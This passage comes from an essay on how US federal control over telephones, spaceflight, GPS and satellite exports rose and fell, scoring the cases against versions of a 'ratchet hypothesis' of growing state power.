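The Communications Act of 1934 put interstate telephone service under the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), while the states regulated local service. The Bell System owned most local telephone companies, the long-distance network, its equipment manufacturer and a research laboratory. It also owned the telephones in people's homes, and its regulator-approved terms of service barred customers from attaching other equipment.

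Officials accepted the monopoly because they believed one network could serve everyone more cheaply than several. This was doubtful for the early telephone system. Operators connected calls by hand, and each switchboard could handle only about 10,000 lines, so a growing city needed more switchboards and more cables between them. An AT&T vice-president told Congress in 1919 that the profit on each telephone fell as the number of telephones rose. Automatic switches later weakened this objection, but by then both the company and its regulators supported the monopoly.

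AT&T had forbidden the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic cup that snapped onto a telephone's mouthpiece to keep conversations private, and the FCC had sided with the company. In the first loosening of telephone regulation, a federal appeals court overruled the FCC in 1956. Thomas Carter, a Texan businessman, then sold the Carterfone, which connected a two-way radio to an ordinary telephone so that someone in an oil field could talk to someone in an office. AT&T claimed that such devices could harm the network.

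According to Temin, a historian of the Bell System, the FCC had readily accepted such arguments in the 1940s and 1950s. But its staff had begun to study how computers would use telephone lines, and they now demanded that AT&T explain exactly what the damage would be. In *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968), a decision by Commissioner Nicholas Johnson, the FCC ruled that AT&T's ban had been unlawful from the start. Companies could now sell telephones, answering machines and modems to AT&T's customers, and by the late 1970s a product only had to meet published technical standards.

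Microwave radio opened long-distance calling to competition because it carried calls between towers, without cable laid across the country. In 1969 the FCC let a small company called MCI offer private lines between Chicago and St Louis, and in 1971 it opened that business to others. Regulators kept long-distance prices above cost to hold down the price of local service. This helped attract competitors, because a new company that sold only long-distance calls could undercut AT&T and still make money.

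In 1975 MCI began selling Execunet, which let customers dial long-distance calls through ordinary telephones. After four months of strong sales in Texas, AT&T complained to the FCC that MCI had no authority to offer the service, according to the Hagley Museum and Library. The FCC agreed, but the D.C. Circuit overturned its decision in 1977 because the commission had never determined that the public interest required a monopoly. When the FCC then ruled that AT&T need not connect Execunet calls to its local lines, the court ordered the connections in 1978. The FCC had meant to allow competition only in peripheral parts of the business, but the court extended it to ordinary long-distance calls.

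### The break-up of AT&T

The Justice Department first sued AT&T in 1949 to separate it from its equipment factory. AT&T asked the Defense Department for help, and the case ended in 1956 with a settlement that left the company intact. In 1974 the Justice Department sued again. AT&T's strategy was to challenge the suit's legality, delay it and seek help from Congress, according to History of Computer Communications, an online history. A bill that would have protected its long-distance monopoly failed, as did several attempts to rewrite the 1934 act. The FCC told the court that the act gave it no explicit power to change AT&T's structure.

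The Defense Department intervened again in 1981 with a study that called for keeping the Bell System as a regulated monopoly for reasons of national security. In *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co*, Judge Harold Greene (1981) admitted the study as evidence because he found that officials had held this view since at least 1956. But he also found that they had taken almost all of its technical content from AT&T, the defendant, without seriously checking it, and had let no other outside company comment on the draft. He therefore gave the study less weight than he would have given independent work.

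William Baxter, a law professor whom President Ronald Reagan had put in charge of antitrust, continued the case. The Justice Department and AT&T announced a settlement on 8 January 1982. On 1 January 1984, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AT and T Divestiture*, AT&T gave up its 22 local companies, which became seven regional ones. The magazine *American Heritage* reports that they held about three-quarters of the Bell System's assets, worth some $115 billion.

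The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982) required the local companies to give every long-distance carrier connections equal in type, quality and price to those they gave AT&T. It barred them from selling long-distance calls, providing information services or making equipment. The Defense Department did not get the single company it wanted, but the judgment required the local companies to maintain one point of contact for national security and emergencies.

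The settlement reduced one kind of control but created another, because for the next twelve years a local company that wanted to enter a forbidden business had to persuade Greene's court that it could not use its monopoly to harm competition there. Congress ended this court supervision with the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which overrode state laws that protected local monopolies. The Act also required the established local companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors. In return, a regional company could sell long-distance service once it had opened its own market. The FCC also gained the power to stop applying rules that competition had made unnecessary.

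Some of the companies later recombined. SBC, one of the seven regional companies, bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name, and Verizon, which grew out of another, bought MCI soon afterwards. But they had to compete with mobile, cable and internet services, and the federal government did not resume setting long-distance prices. Congress legalised most of the competition long after engineers, courts and antitrust lawyers had established it.

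### Wiretaps, Chinese carriers and network neutrality

In October 1994, ten years after the break-up, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). Investigators who had once worked mostly with a single company now had to deal with many, whose digital switches and mobile networks made wiretaps harder. CALEA requires each carrier to build its network so it can pick out one customer's calls and deliver them to an agency with a court order, without the customer noticing. Congress authorised $500 million to help pay for the changes. In 2005 the FCC extended the duty to broadband providers and internet telephone services, and a court upheld the decision. Official demands for access to encrypted data go further than CALEA.

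Controls on foreign carriers grew in the same way, under an old law. Section 214 of the 1934 act requires a company to obtain a certificate before it offers certain telephone services. Its purpose was economic, to prevent wasteful duplication, and by the late 1990s the FCC granted most certificates almost automatically. In 2019 the FCC used it to refuse China Mobile on national security grounds, and in 2021 and 2022 it revoked the authority of China Telecom, China Unicom and two smaller companies under Chinese state ownership. As the reserve-power version would predict, the FCC could still use for national security a power it had largely stopped using to limit competition.

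The government then restricted equipment. A 2020 law directed the FCC to list products that threaten national security and created a fund to help small carriers replace equipment from the Chinese makers Huawei and ZTE. In 2022 the FCC stopped approving new equipment from both companies, and in October 2025 it extended the ban to new devices that contain certain components from companies on its list.

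Security duties sometimes shrink too. In January 2025, after Chinese hackers broke into American telephone networks, the FCC ruled that CALEA obliged carriers to protect their networks against intruders. In November, under a new chairman, the FCC withdrew the ruling, but carriers' duty to support wiretaps did not change.

Rules on network neutrality, which stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites or charging them for priority, have followed neither pattern. They depend mainly on whether the law treats broadband as a telephone-like service, which the FCC can regulate closely, or as an information service, which it mostly can't. The FCC adopted rules in 2010, and a court struck down most of them in 2014. A Democratic majority on the commission reclassified broadband in 2015, a Republican majority reversed this in 2017, and a Democratic majority restored it in April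 2024. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit ruled that the FCC had misread the statute. Because courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, a future commission can't simply reclassify broadband again, and federal rules would probably need an act of Congress. Some states, including California, have their own rules.

### Economic and security control

A defender of the ratchet hypothesis could object that price and entry rules were economic regulation of mature industries, that a government can abandon such rules without risk, and that their repeal is therefore no evidence about controls that protect national security.

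Neither industry was especially mature when the government lifted its controls. Air traffic had grown rapidly for forty years, and microwave radio and computers were transforming the telephone network. Officials also did not regard the rules as purely economic. The 1938 act named national defence among its purposes, and the Defense Department fought for a single telephone company in both antitrust cases. It lost the second, so the government gave up an arrangement its own military considered vital.

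The objection is more persuasive about which controls disappeared. American telephone companies were subject to economic and security controls at the same time, so the technology, firms and period were the same for both. Price and entry rules for American companies largely disappeared, while wiretap duties, limits on foreign carriers and bans on foreign equipment grew. Similarly, airlines can set their own fares, but passengers go through federal screening and foreign shareholding is limited. Whether a control survives seems to depend less on the technology it covers than on its purpose.

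The 1918 takeover is a partial exception, because Congress gave up control it had justified on security grounds. But the justification was weak, because no emergency existed when the government took the lines, and the officials who asked for them had wanted public ownership before the war. The 1982 settlement is more informative because the security interest was real. The government wanted telephone companies that could work together in a national emergency, and it found that requiring them to maintain a common point of contact could replace a nationwide monopoly.

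## Spaceflight: from government operator to government customer

Airlines and telephone companies were private firms under government rules, but in American spaceflight the government ran the service itself. Until the 1980s, a company normally had to ask the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) to launch its satellites. In 2024 American companies carried out 154 launches, nearly 60 per cent of the world total, and NASA now pays one of them to carry its astronauts. The change owed much to the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, so the case directly tests the claim that crises enlarge the state.

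### A monopoly without a law

The US government had a monopoly on rockets because it was the manufacturers' only customer, and no statute reserved rockets to it. From 1963 to 1982, American manufacturers built expendable rockets, which fly only once, solely under contract to NASA or the Defense Department, according to *Origins of the Commercial Space Industry*, a Federal Aviation Administration history. When companies and foreign governments began buying communications satellites in the early 1970s, they paid NASA to launch them. NASA bought each rocket from its maker and supervised the contractor who launched it.

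Europe's Ariane rocket, which first flew in 1979, gave customers an alternative. The American government, meanwhile, planned to retire every expendable rocket except the small Scout and put all satellites, public and private, on the Shuttle. It stopped funding expendable rockets in 1983. NASA hoped that commercial cargo would help pay for the Shuttle, but it charged customers far less than the flights cost.

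A private launch was legal but difficult. In 1982 Space Services, a Texan company, launched a test rocket from an island off the Texas coast. By the FAA's count, it had to deal with 18 federal agencies and 22 statutes. The approvals it needed included an arms export licence from the State Department, because the rocket would leave the country.

Under the U.S. *Commercial Space Launch Act* (1984), a company needed one main licence, from the Transportation Department, which had 180 days to decide. President Ronald Reagan had picked that department partly because of its experience deregulating airlines and railways. The act also let companies use spare government launch sites for no more than the direct cost.

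The same law gave officials broad powers over private rockets. The transportation secretary could refuse or revoke a licence to protect public safety, national security or foreign policy, and could immediately halt a launch with an emergency order that stayed in force during any appeal. Licence holders had to admit federal observers to their launch sites and factories. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires each country to authorise and supervise its companies' activities in space, so Congress could not have let companies launch without a licence.

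### Challenger and the end of the Shuttle's commercial business

Few companies used the new law at first. The U.S. Department of Transportation had expected to help them by removing regulations, but it concluded that the greatest barrier was "a highly subsidized shuttle system" that forced them to compete with their own government.

On 28 January 1986 *Challenger* broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven and grounding the shuttle fleet. NASA had contracts to launch 44 commercial satellites by 1994, but officials thought it could launch only about 15 before the contracts expired. Ariane could launch eight times a year and was fully booked. *Private Launchers Can Ease America's Space Vehicle Crisis* (Copulos 1986), a June paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, reported that American companies were even turning to China for launches.

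On 15 August 1986, Reagan announced that NASA would build a replacement orbiter but would "no longer be in the business of launching private satellites" (Reagan Library, 1986). He exempted satellites that needed the Shuttle's special abilities or mattered to foreign policy. NASA had tried to keep its customers, according to *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (Hackler, 2014), a history NASA published. In 1988 Reagan went further and told federal agencies to buy their launches from companies.

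The companies had promised to be ready in 30 to 36 months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Private Firms Eager to Launch Commercial Satellites* (1986). The first licensed commercial orbital launch, by McDonnell Douglas, put a satellite into orbit on 27 August 1989, 36 months after Reagan's announcement. Public money had paid for most of what the new industry sold, and McDonnell Douglas could move so quickly because it used a Delta, a type of rocket it had built for the government for decades.

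An emergency therefore led the government to give up a service, whereas in Higgs's model emergencies lead it to expand. Higgs's emphasis on beliefs helps to explain the difference. Reagan had made private launches a national goal in 1982, and the accident removed the main obstacle to it. A president who believed in public enterprise could have ordered more government rockets instead. The accident also left NASA with only three orbiters, so each commercial satellite took up room that the military wanted.

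Federal spending still rose. NASA received $272 million for the replacement orbiter in the 1987 budget and expected to need another $1.4 billion over the next two years. A study based on spending data would have found that the state was growing as it gave up its launch monopoly.

### Shared liability and the ban on passenger rules

Ending the Shuttle's subsidy left open who would pay if a rocket fell on a town. International treaties make the United States liable for damage that its companies' launches cause abroad, and the 1984 act left the companies exposed to claims of any size. Launch firms told a House subcommittee in 1987 that insurance was a major barrier. European governments had promised to cover large claims against the firms' rival Arianespace, which sold Ariane launches.

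Congress responded in 1988 by dividing the risk into layers. The government calculates the maximum probable loss from a launch, and the company must insure itself for that amount, up to $500 million for claims by outsiders and $100 million for damage to government property. If the company must carry $200 million of coverage for outsiders and an accident does them $900 million of damage, insurers pay the first $200 million, and the government may pay the other $700 million if Congress appropriates the money. The government's share can reach $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, and the company is responsible for anything beyond that. No accident has yet led to a federal payment.

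The House approved the final bill by 355 votes to 1, according to The Space Review's *Congress and commerce in the final frontier (part 1)*. Federal cover was temporary, but Congress has kept renewing it, most recently until September 2028, as SpaceNews reported. The cover also gives companies a reason to want a licence, because only licensed launches qualify.

In 2004, Congress barred the FAA, which had taken over launch licensing, from issuing most rules to protect people aboard private spacecraft. The ban was to last eight years so that the industry could gain experience first. Passengers must receive a written warning of the risks. The FAA can still regulate crews, and it can forbid a design or practice that has killed or seriously injured someone, or nearly did.

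This "learning period" was due to end in 2012. Congress has extended it several times, and it now runs until 1 January 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026). In 2023 the FAA told Congress that it and the industry were ready for a new safety framework, and the RAND Corporation, a research institute hired by the FAA, advised letting the ban expire. An industry committee disagreed in April 2025, saying the business was still at an early stage. Companies were meant to use the time to write voluntary standards, but their progress has been slow.

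Unlike the expiry dates on wartime powers, this one favours control, because the FAA regains its power unless the industry wins a new vote. The industry has won every vote so far. A few companies have a great deal at stake and there are very few passengers, so Higgs's account of lobbying also fits this case, even though the lobby is opposing control.

No paying passenger has died on one of these flights, although a test flight in 2014 killed a pilot. A fatal accident would show whether the ban can survive an event like Three Mile Island, which transformed nuclear regulation.

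### Fixed prices for cargo and crew

NASA kept flying its own astronauts and cargo on the Shuttle until 2011. After NASA lost a second orbiter, *Columbia*, in 2003, President George W. Bush decided to retire the fleet and told the agency to seek commercial transport to the International Space Station. In 2005 the agency's administrator, Michael Griffin, set aside $500 million to help companies develop this transport.

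Under a traditional "cost-plus" contract, NASA pays a company's costs and a fee, bears any overrun and ends up owning the hardware. From 2006 it instead paid companies fixed sums for reaching agreed milestones. The companies had to contribute their own money, and they kept the vehicles. SpaceX, then a young company founded by Elon Musk, spent $454 million of its own alongside $396 million from NASA. Rocketplane Kistler failed to raise enough private money, so NASA dropped it in 2007 and brought in Orbital Sciences. SpaceX delivered its first cargo to the International Space Station in May 2012, and Orbital followed in September 2013.

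The best evidence on cost is *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program* (2017), by the NASA analyst Zapata. A NASA cost model estimated that developing SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would cost $4.0 billion under traditional methods, or $1.7 billion under more commercial ones. NASA confirmed that SpaceX spent about $390 million on Falcon 9 and a smaller predecessor combined. That is about a tenth of the higher estimate and a quarter of the lower one, though NASA might not have spent what the model predicted.

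Zapata also compared the cost per kilogram of cargo delivered to the station, in 2017 dollars and including payments for failed flights. It was about $89,000 with SpaceX and $135,000 with Orbital, versus about $272,000 on the Shuttle. This is somewhat unfair to the Shuttle, which also carried astronauts on those trips, but the private services would probably still be cheaper after a generous allowance for that.

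Cargo prices later rose despite competition. NASA's second round of contracts, awarded in 2016, cost 14 per cent more per kilogram than the first, according to a NASA audit described in Space.com's *NASA Will Pay More for Less ISS Cargo Under New Commercial Contracts*.

Crew transport has a more mixed record. After the Shuttle retired, NASA bought seats on Russia's Soyuz for as much as $90 million each. In 2014 it awarded fixed-price contracts worth $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX. NASA certified SpaceX's capsule in 2020, three years late, but has still not certified Boeing's Starliner. Starliner's first flight with a crew, in June 2024, was supposed to last about ten days, but its two astronauts came home in March 2025 on a SpaceX capsule.

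NASA also did not always keep to the fixed price. GeekWire's *NASA watchdog report sharpens SpaceX vs. Boeing spaceship cost debate* reported that in 2016 the agency agreed to pay Boeing $287 million more than the contract required. NASA had given up close supervision in return for a lower price, and its auditors later found that it had been overconfident in Boeing and had not used its limited rights to see flight simulator data before the 2024 test.

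### Satellite exports: from Commerce to State and back

The Shuttle's withdrawal from the market also affected export policy, because more satellite owners wanted foreign rockets after 1986 and an American satellite launched on one is legally an export. For more than twenty years, responsibility for licensing these exports moved between the Commerce Department and the State Department, whose munitions rules were stricter.

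| Period | Who licensed exports of commercial communications satellites |
|---|---|
| Before 1992 | State |
| 1992–1996 | State and Commerce, depending on the satellite |
| 1996–March 1999 | Commerce |
| March 1999–November 2014 | State |
| Since November 2014 | Commerce, for most satellites |

The dispute grew out of a crash in February 1996, when a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral failed soon after launch and came down near a village. Loral engineers helped review the failure, and the findings reached the Chinese without a licence. Hughes, another satellite maker, had advised the Chinese after an earlier failure. In April 1998 the *New York Times* revealed a criminal investigation of both companies, according to a Congressional Research Service report on satellite exports to China. The fear was that advice on launching satellites would also improve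 Chinese missiles.

That October, Congress passed a law returning all commercial satellites and their components to the munitions list by 15 March 1999 (Bureau of Export Administration, 1999). Because the change was made by statute, no president could reverse it alone in the way that Clinton reversed the limits on encryption in 2000.

American satellite manufacturers then lost market share, although estimates of their starting share differ. The Space Review puts the American share of the market for large communications satellites at an average of 83 per cent before the change. CSIS, a Washington research institute, gives 63 per cent of satellite manufacturing for 1996 to 1998. Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008), named after the State Department's arms export rules, cites Satellite Industry Association figures in which the share fell from 61 per cent in 2000 to 41 per cent in 2005.

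Together, the last two sources make it plausible that the rules reduced the share. It hardly moved until 2000 and then dropped by a third in five years, as one would expect if buyers reacted to the rules when they placed new orders. But the timing also fits other causes. The State Department blamed stronger competition and technical faults in American satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*. The study covered in that article was also partly the work of the industry's own association.

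Better evidence is that European firms advertised satellites as free of American export controls, which would have been pointless unless some buyers cared about the controls. Robert Gates, then the defence secretary, complained in 2010 that this marketing was drawing away customers and some of the best engineers. The rules probably reduced American firms' sales, but no one has separated their effect from that of European competition well enough to estimate the loss.

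The Defense Department helped bring about the reversal. Congress had asked for a study of the risks of loosening the rules, and *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), by the Departments of Defense and State, favoured moving imaging satellites of limited performance and most communications satellites to the Commerce Department's list. Breaking Defense reported that both aerospace companies and unions supported reform. In January 2013 Congress gave the president back the power to reclassify satellites, and most of them moved to the Commerce list in November 2014.

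Congress put the stricter rules into effect in five months but took about 15 years to undo them. William Reinsch, who had run export controls in the Clinton administration, said in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011) that the market share was "permanently lost".

For most buyers, the rules returned roughly to where they had been in 1996, and in October 2024 Commerce eased them again, mainly for allies. These changes are a counterexample to the net version of the ratchet hypothesis. China is the exception, because the 2013 law forbids exporting American satellites there or launching them on Chinese rockets. American officials had often approved such launches in the 1990s.

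### GPS accuracy and the systems that other states built

The government also loosened its control over a system it still owns, the Global Positioning System (GPS). The Defense Department built GPS, and the military runs its satellites, whose signals anyone with a receiver can use for free. To keep enemies from using the signals to aim weapons, the military added a deliberate error to the civilian signal, a practice called selective availability. The error could put a position off by up to 100 metres. Without it, the system could have been accurate to about 20 metres.

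The error became less useful over time because a receiver at a known location can measure it and broadcast a correction to others nearby, as the US Coast Guard was doing for ships in the 1990s. The military had switched the error off during the 1991 Gulf War because many American troops carried civilian receivers. Like the limits on computing speed, the restriction mostly affected people who were no threat.

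The U.S. Congress wanted GPS to become a world standard and included a section on promoting it in the Commercial Space Act of 1998. Clinton ended selective availability, the deliberate error in civilian GPS signals, on 1 May 2000, after the military had shown that it could deny GPS signals in a chosen region. In 2007 the Defense Department announced that it would stop buying satellites capable of adding the error, which meant giving up the means to restore the restriction. Few controls on other technologies have ended so completely, though the government kept the ability to jam GPS locally.

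Other governments built their own systems anyway. The European Union went ahead with Galileo despite American objections that its signals could interfere with military use of GPS, a dispute the two sides settled in 2004. Galileo began service in December 2016. Russia restored its Cold War system, GLONASS, to global coverage in 2011, and China completed the global version of BeiDou in 2020. Commercial ambition was part of the reason, but these governments also did not want to depend on a signal that the American military could deny them, whatever Washington's policy was at the time.

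### What the government still controls

American launch companies still need the FAA's permission to fly. The FAA reviews the safety of each operation, its insurance and its environmental effects, and consults the Defense and State departments about security and foreign policy. By June 2025 it had granted eight licences under its newest rules and refused one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025). The government can also still suspend a licence on national security or foreign policy grounds, a power that dates from 1984. The reserve-power version of the ratchet hypothesis fits well here.

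The government has struggled to loosen control through its newest rules, known as Part 450. President Donald Trump ordered a simplification in 2018, and the FAA replaced four sets of detailed requirements with one set of safety goals that companies could meet in their own way. It gave companies until March 2026 to move to the new system. Many complained that it was slower, because officials with little experience of a new method had to judge whether it was safe enough. The statute gives the FAA 180 days to decide, but that period begins only after preliminary talks that some firms say can last for years.

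The FAA has since tried again to ease its rules. On 5 October 2026 it dropped a limit meant to reduce the risk to aircraft from falling debris, according to *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris* (Head, 2026), in the aviation publication The Air Current. The next day it proposed five changes to Part 450, one of which would combine three safety analyses into a single submission. In November it proposed three more, including one that defines when a company need not abort a flight. The Transportation Department plans a larger overhaul in 2027 and is hiring more licensing staff, according to its *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space* (2026). Most of these changes are still proposals, and none would remove the need for a licence.

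Private imaging satellites need a separate licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, part of the Commerce Department. A 1984 law required operators to offer their images to every customer on the same terms. Congress dropped that requirement in 1992, but the government kept the power to restrict imaging for security or foreign policy reasons. In 2020 the Commerce Department greatly reduced the conditions on satellites whose images are no better than those available from foreign companies. This made foreign availability, an argument that had helped to loosen controls on encryption, part of the licensing test.

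Officials have often found it easier to control commercial satellite images by buying them than through licences. When the war in Afghanistan began in 2001, the US government bought exclusive rights to images of the country from the best commercial imaging satellite instead of ordering the operator to stop taking them. In March 2025 it suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images that the US had been paying for, without needing to restrict the company that took them.

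The government has similar influence over launches. Launching American government satellites generated 22 per cent of the world's launch revenue in 2024. The 1998 act directs federal agencies, with some exceptions, to buy launches from American companies, which limits the government's freedom to run its own launch service again. NASA has kept one large rocket of its own, the Space Launch System, for missions to the Moon.

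### Dependence on SpaceX

A customer has influence only if it can buy from someone else. SpaceX carries out about five out of six American launches, including those of its own satellites. NASA paid for more than one cargo ship and more than one crew capsule to avoid relying on a single company. But Northrop Grumman, which took over Orbital's business, now launches its cargo ship on SpaceX's Falcon 9, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Unlocking the Future Space Economy* (2026). Because Starliner is uncertified, all American crew and cargo flights to the space station depend on Falcon 9.

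The government's weak bargaining position with SpaceX became public in June 2025. During a quarrel over a budget bill, Trump suggested cancelling Musk's government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would start retiring the capsule that carries NASA's astronauts, but withdrew the threat within hours. According to press reports, officials then reviewed the company's contracts and concluded that the government needed most of them.

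Neither side could easily carry out its threat, because SpaceX also depends on federal revenue and FAA licences. The FAA can fine the company, and in 2024 it proposed penalties of $633,009 over two launches, a trivial sum for a company its size. It has a stronger power to stop the flights, but that would also halt NASA's supplies and many military launches. The government's legal power has not shrunk, but using it would now disrupt the government's own programmes much more.

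A contract can also give officials influence that regulation does not. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. The following year the Defense Department signed its own contract for Starlink service in Ukraine, so it no longer relied on decisions Musk made alone.

The military has tried to preserve competition by buying launches from more than one company. In April 2025 the Space Force divided 54 planned launches, worth about $13.7 billion, among SpaceX (28), United Launch Alliance (19) and Blue Origin (7). At that time, United Launch Alliance's new rocket had flown twice and Blue Origin's had flown once.

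## What the cases show when counted together

The federal government has used several kinds of control on most strategic technologies, and they have moved in different directions. The table compares American federal control in December 2026 with its earlier course. "Fallen" means the government has made a large, lasting cut from the peak, even if some control remains. "Kept" means the control is about as strict as it was, and "grown" means it is wider or stricter. "Returned" means the control fell and the government later restored part of it. A dash means there was little control of that kind, or none separate from another column.

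| Technology | Ownership | Entry and price rules | Operating or release licences | Export limits | Secrecy | Contract pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Fallen | – | Grown | Kept | Fallen | Returned |
| Nuclear weapons | Kept | – | – | – | Kept | – |
| Encryption | – | – | – | Fallen | – | Fallen |
| Computers | – | – | – | Returned | – | – |
| Airlines | Grown | Fallen | Kept | – | – | Fallen |
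| Telephones | Fallen | Fallen | Returned | – | – | – |
| Spaceflight | Fallen | – | Kept | Fallen | Fallen | Grown |

Of the 22 controls in the table, 11 have fallen, five have stayed about the same, three have grown and three have returned. Both sets of entry and price rules fell, but none of the four licensing systems did. These totals are a rough guide at best because they give equal weight to very different controls, such as the airline fare system and a failed order for encryption chips.

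### Judgements open to dispute

Nuclear power and nuclear weapons need separate rows because the government gave up owning reactor fuel but never let anyone else own a warhead. Ownership of nuclear power is marked "fallen". It could arguably be "returned", since the government's recent partnership with Westinghouse includes an equity stake, but a stake in one company is small beside the old monopoly. Reactor licensing counts as "grown" because the rules are still far heavier than in 1954, despite the easing since 2024. Export limits count as "kept" because the U.S. Congress expressly preserved the power to impose safeguards on exported nuclear material when it ended compulsory federal ownership of fuel in 1964. Contracts count as "returned" because of the enrichment orders of 2026.

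Officials tried to stop people publishing encryption source code, which looks like secrecy, but they did it through export rules. Marking it under secrecy as well would count one retreat twice. The Clipper chip order was an attempt at pressure, but hardly any private buyers responded, so some readers would leave that cell empty. The table excludes British orders to Apple because it covers only American rules.

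The entry for computers depends on what counts as the same technology. Most of the rise in the old speed limits for computer exports only kept pace with faster machines, though the limit for military buyers rose well beyond that. The entry is "returned" because the Commerce Department has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022. If those chips were counted as a new technology, the entry would be "fallen" and the chips would have their own row.

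Airline ownership is marked "grown" because the federal government now runs passenger screening, which private firms used to run. Telephone licences are marked "returned" because regulators revived a certificate whose approval had been almost automatic and used it to exclude Chinese carriers. Wiretap duties fit none of the six columns well, because they govern how a company designs its network. Counting them as an operating condition would change the telephone entry to "grown".

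In spaceflight, the government withheld accurate information by deliberately adding error to civilian GPS signals, though this was not secrecy in the ordinary sense. Export limits on satellites fell for most buyers, but according to Wolf's *Space Export Controls Update* (2014), the law that allowed the change still bans exports of these satellites to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism.

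### The three versions, row by row

| Technology | Strong version | Net version | Reserve-power version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Refutes | Supports | Supports for licences, refutes for fuel ownership |
| Nuclear weapons | Supports | Supports | No test, because the rules are in force |
| Encryption | Refutes | Supports | Supports |
| Computers | Refutes | Supports | Supports |
| Airlines | Refutes | Refutes for fares, supports for screening | Refutes for fares |
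| Telephones | Refutes | Refutes for the 1918 takeover | Supports |
| Spaceflight | Refutes | Refutes for most satellite exports | Supports for launches, refutes for GPS accuracy |

Only nuclear weapons fit the strong version of the ratchet hypothesis, that control never falls. The net version, that control falls but stays above its starting level, fits more cases, but nuclear power and electronic computers fit it automatically because they had no earlier level of control to return to. Air fares, the telephone takeover and satellite exports did have an earlier level, and all three count against the net version.

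The telephone case supports the reserve-power version, although Congress ended federal operation of the lines in 1919. Under section 706 of the Communications Act, a president who proclaims that a war or threat of war exists can again take control of telephone facilities, but must compensate the owners. Officials have no comparable general power over air fares and domestic routes.

Grogan (2026) takes a rival view in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, arguing that AI is coming under government authority, as every earlier technology with civilian and military uses did once it changed the balance of power between states. This is true in a weak sense, since every row in the table includes some surviving federal authority. But in that sense it was true of encryption in 1992, when exporters of strong products needed a munitions licence, and it is equally true today, when most people can publish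 encryption code without telling the government.

### Conditions that came before a loosening

Five conditions recur in the cases where control fell: suppliers outside the government's reach, organised firms that bore the cost of the control, an official or court willing to act, a fading threat, and a less burdensome way to keep the security benefit. Each has also been present in cases where a control stayed in place.

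Suppliers outside the government's reach helped to end several controls. Foreign companies could sell encryption, Europe could launch satellites, and airlines that flew only within California did not need the Civil Aeronautics Board's approval for their fares. But a government can resist such pressure for years. The strict rules on satellite exports lasted until 2014, although American makers had lost much of their market share by 2005. Magazines printed the workings of the hydrogen bomb in 1979, yet the law that makes such information secret from the moment it is created is still in force.

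The satellite makers were also organised and lost sales because of the rules, which should have helped them get the rules loosened, ythey waited 15 years. Reactor companies similarly failed to stop many of the rules that followed Three Mile Island. An organised industry is not necessary for loosening controls either. Fare regulation ended even though most airlines defended it and the passengers who paid for it had no comparable lobby.

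Organised groups can also keep a government body from being abolished. *Policy networks and the US congressional efforts to terminate four federal agencies* (2012) compares three agencies that Congress abolished, including the Civil Aeronautics Board, with the National Endowment for the Arts, which survived. It attributes the difference to the strength of each agency's network of supporters.

The best test of what a willing official can change is the tenure of Hazel O'Leary, who became energy secretary in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. *Will O'Leary Legacy Last?* (Weeks, 1998) describes how she released figures on unannounced nuclear tests and plutonium stocks and ordered a review of what the department kept secret. About 60 experts carried out the review and proposed more than 300 changes, including an end to the born-secret rule.

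Between 1994 and 1996 the department declassified more than 11 million pages or confirmed that they were not secret, but it also created about 2.6 million new classified pages. It still held about 280 million classified pages, which the National Academy of Sciences estimated would take nearly 9,000 person-years to review. Budget cuts had reduced the declassification staff from about 130 to 87. Only Congress could change the statute, and many of O'Leary's critics there suspected the department of weakening American nuclear dominance.

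A Secrecy News (2021) review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy concludes that O'Leary's initiative had limited lasting effect. Her disclosures stood, but later secretaries returned to the older approach. The U.S. Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act again in July 2024 and left the restricted data category in place.

Alfred Kahn also wanted to shrink an agency's powers, and he succeeded at the Civil Aeronautics Board. He could approve cheap fares, which millions of passengers noticed within months. Declassified documents about old nuclear tests mattered a great deal to historians and people living near the sites, but they created no comparable public demand to change the law.

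O'Leary's experience also counts against the idea that control ends when the threat fades. Nuclear secrecy has outlasted the Soviet Union by 35 years, and Congress tightened satellite exports seven years after the Soviet collapse because its concern had shifted to China. Congress also loosened control during the Cold War, ending compulsory government ownership of reactor fuel in 1964, less than two years after the Cuban missile crisis.

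The government could loosen several controls more easily because it had a less restrictive way to keep the security benefit. Licences let it track reactor fuel that it no longer owned, a common point of contact replaced the nationwide telephone monopoly, and the military learned to deny GPS signals in one region instead of degrading them everywhere. Yet the government kept its power to order companies to stop taking satellite pictures even after it found a substitute in 2001, when it bought exclusive rights to images of Afghanistan.

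No single condition is therefore enough to end a control. The satellite and secrecy cases suggest that a control is most likely to fall when someone gains from its end and security officials stop objecting. Satellite makers faced foreign competition and had organised complaints from about 2000, but Congress acted only after the Defense Department concluded in 2012 that looser rules were acceptable. With nuclear secrecy, the secretary was willing and the threat was weaker, but no industry wanted to sell bomb designs. The break-up of AT&T is an exception, because it went ahead in a Justice Department antitrust case despite the Defense Department's objections.

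### A base rate from four loosenings

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases, and forecasters use it as a starting point before they consider what is special about the present one. Four controls from the table lasted for these periods:

- Compulsory government ownership of nuclear fuel, 1946 to 1964: 18 years.
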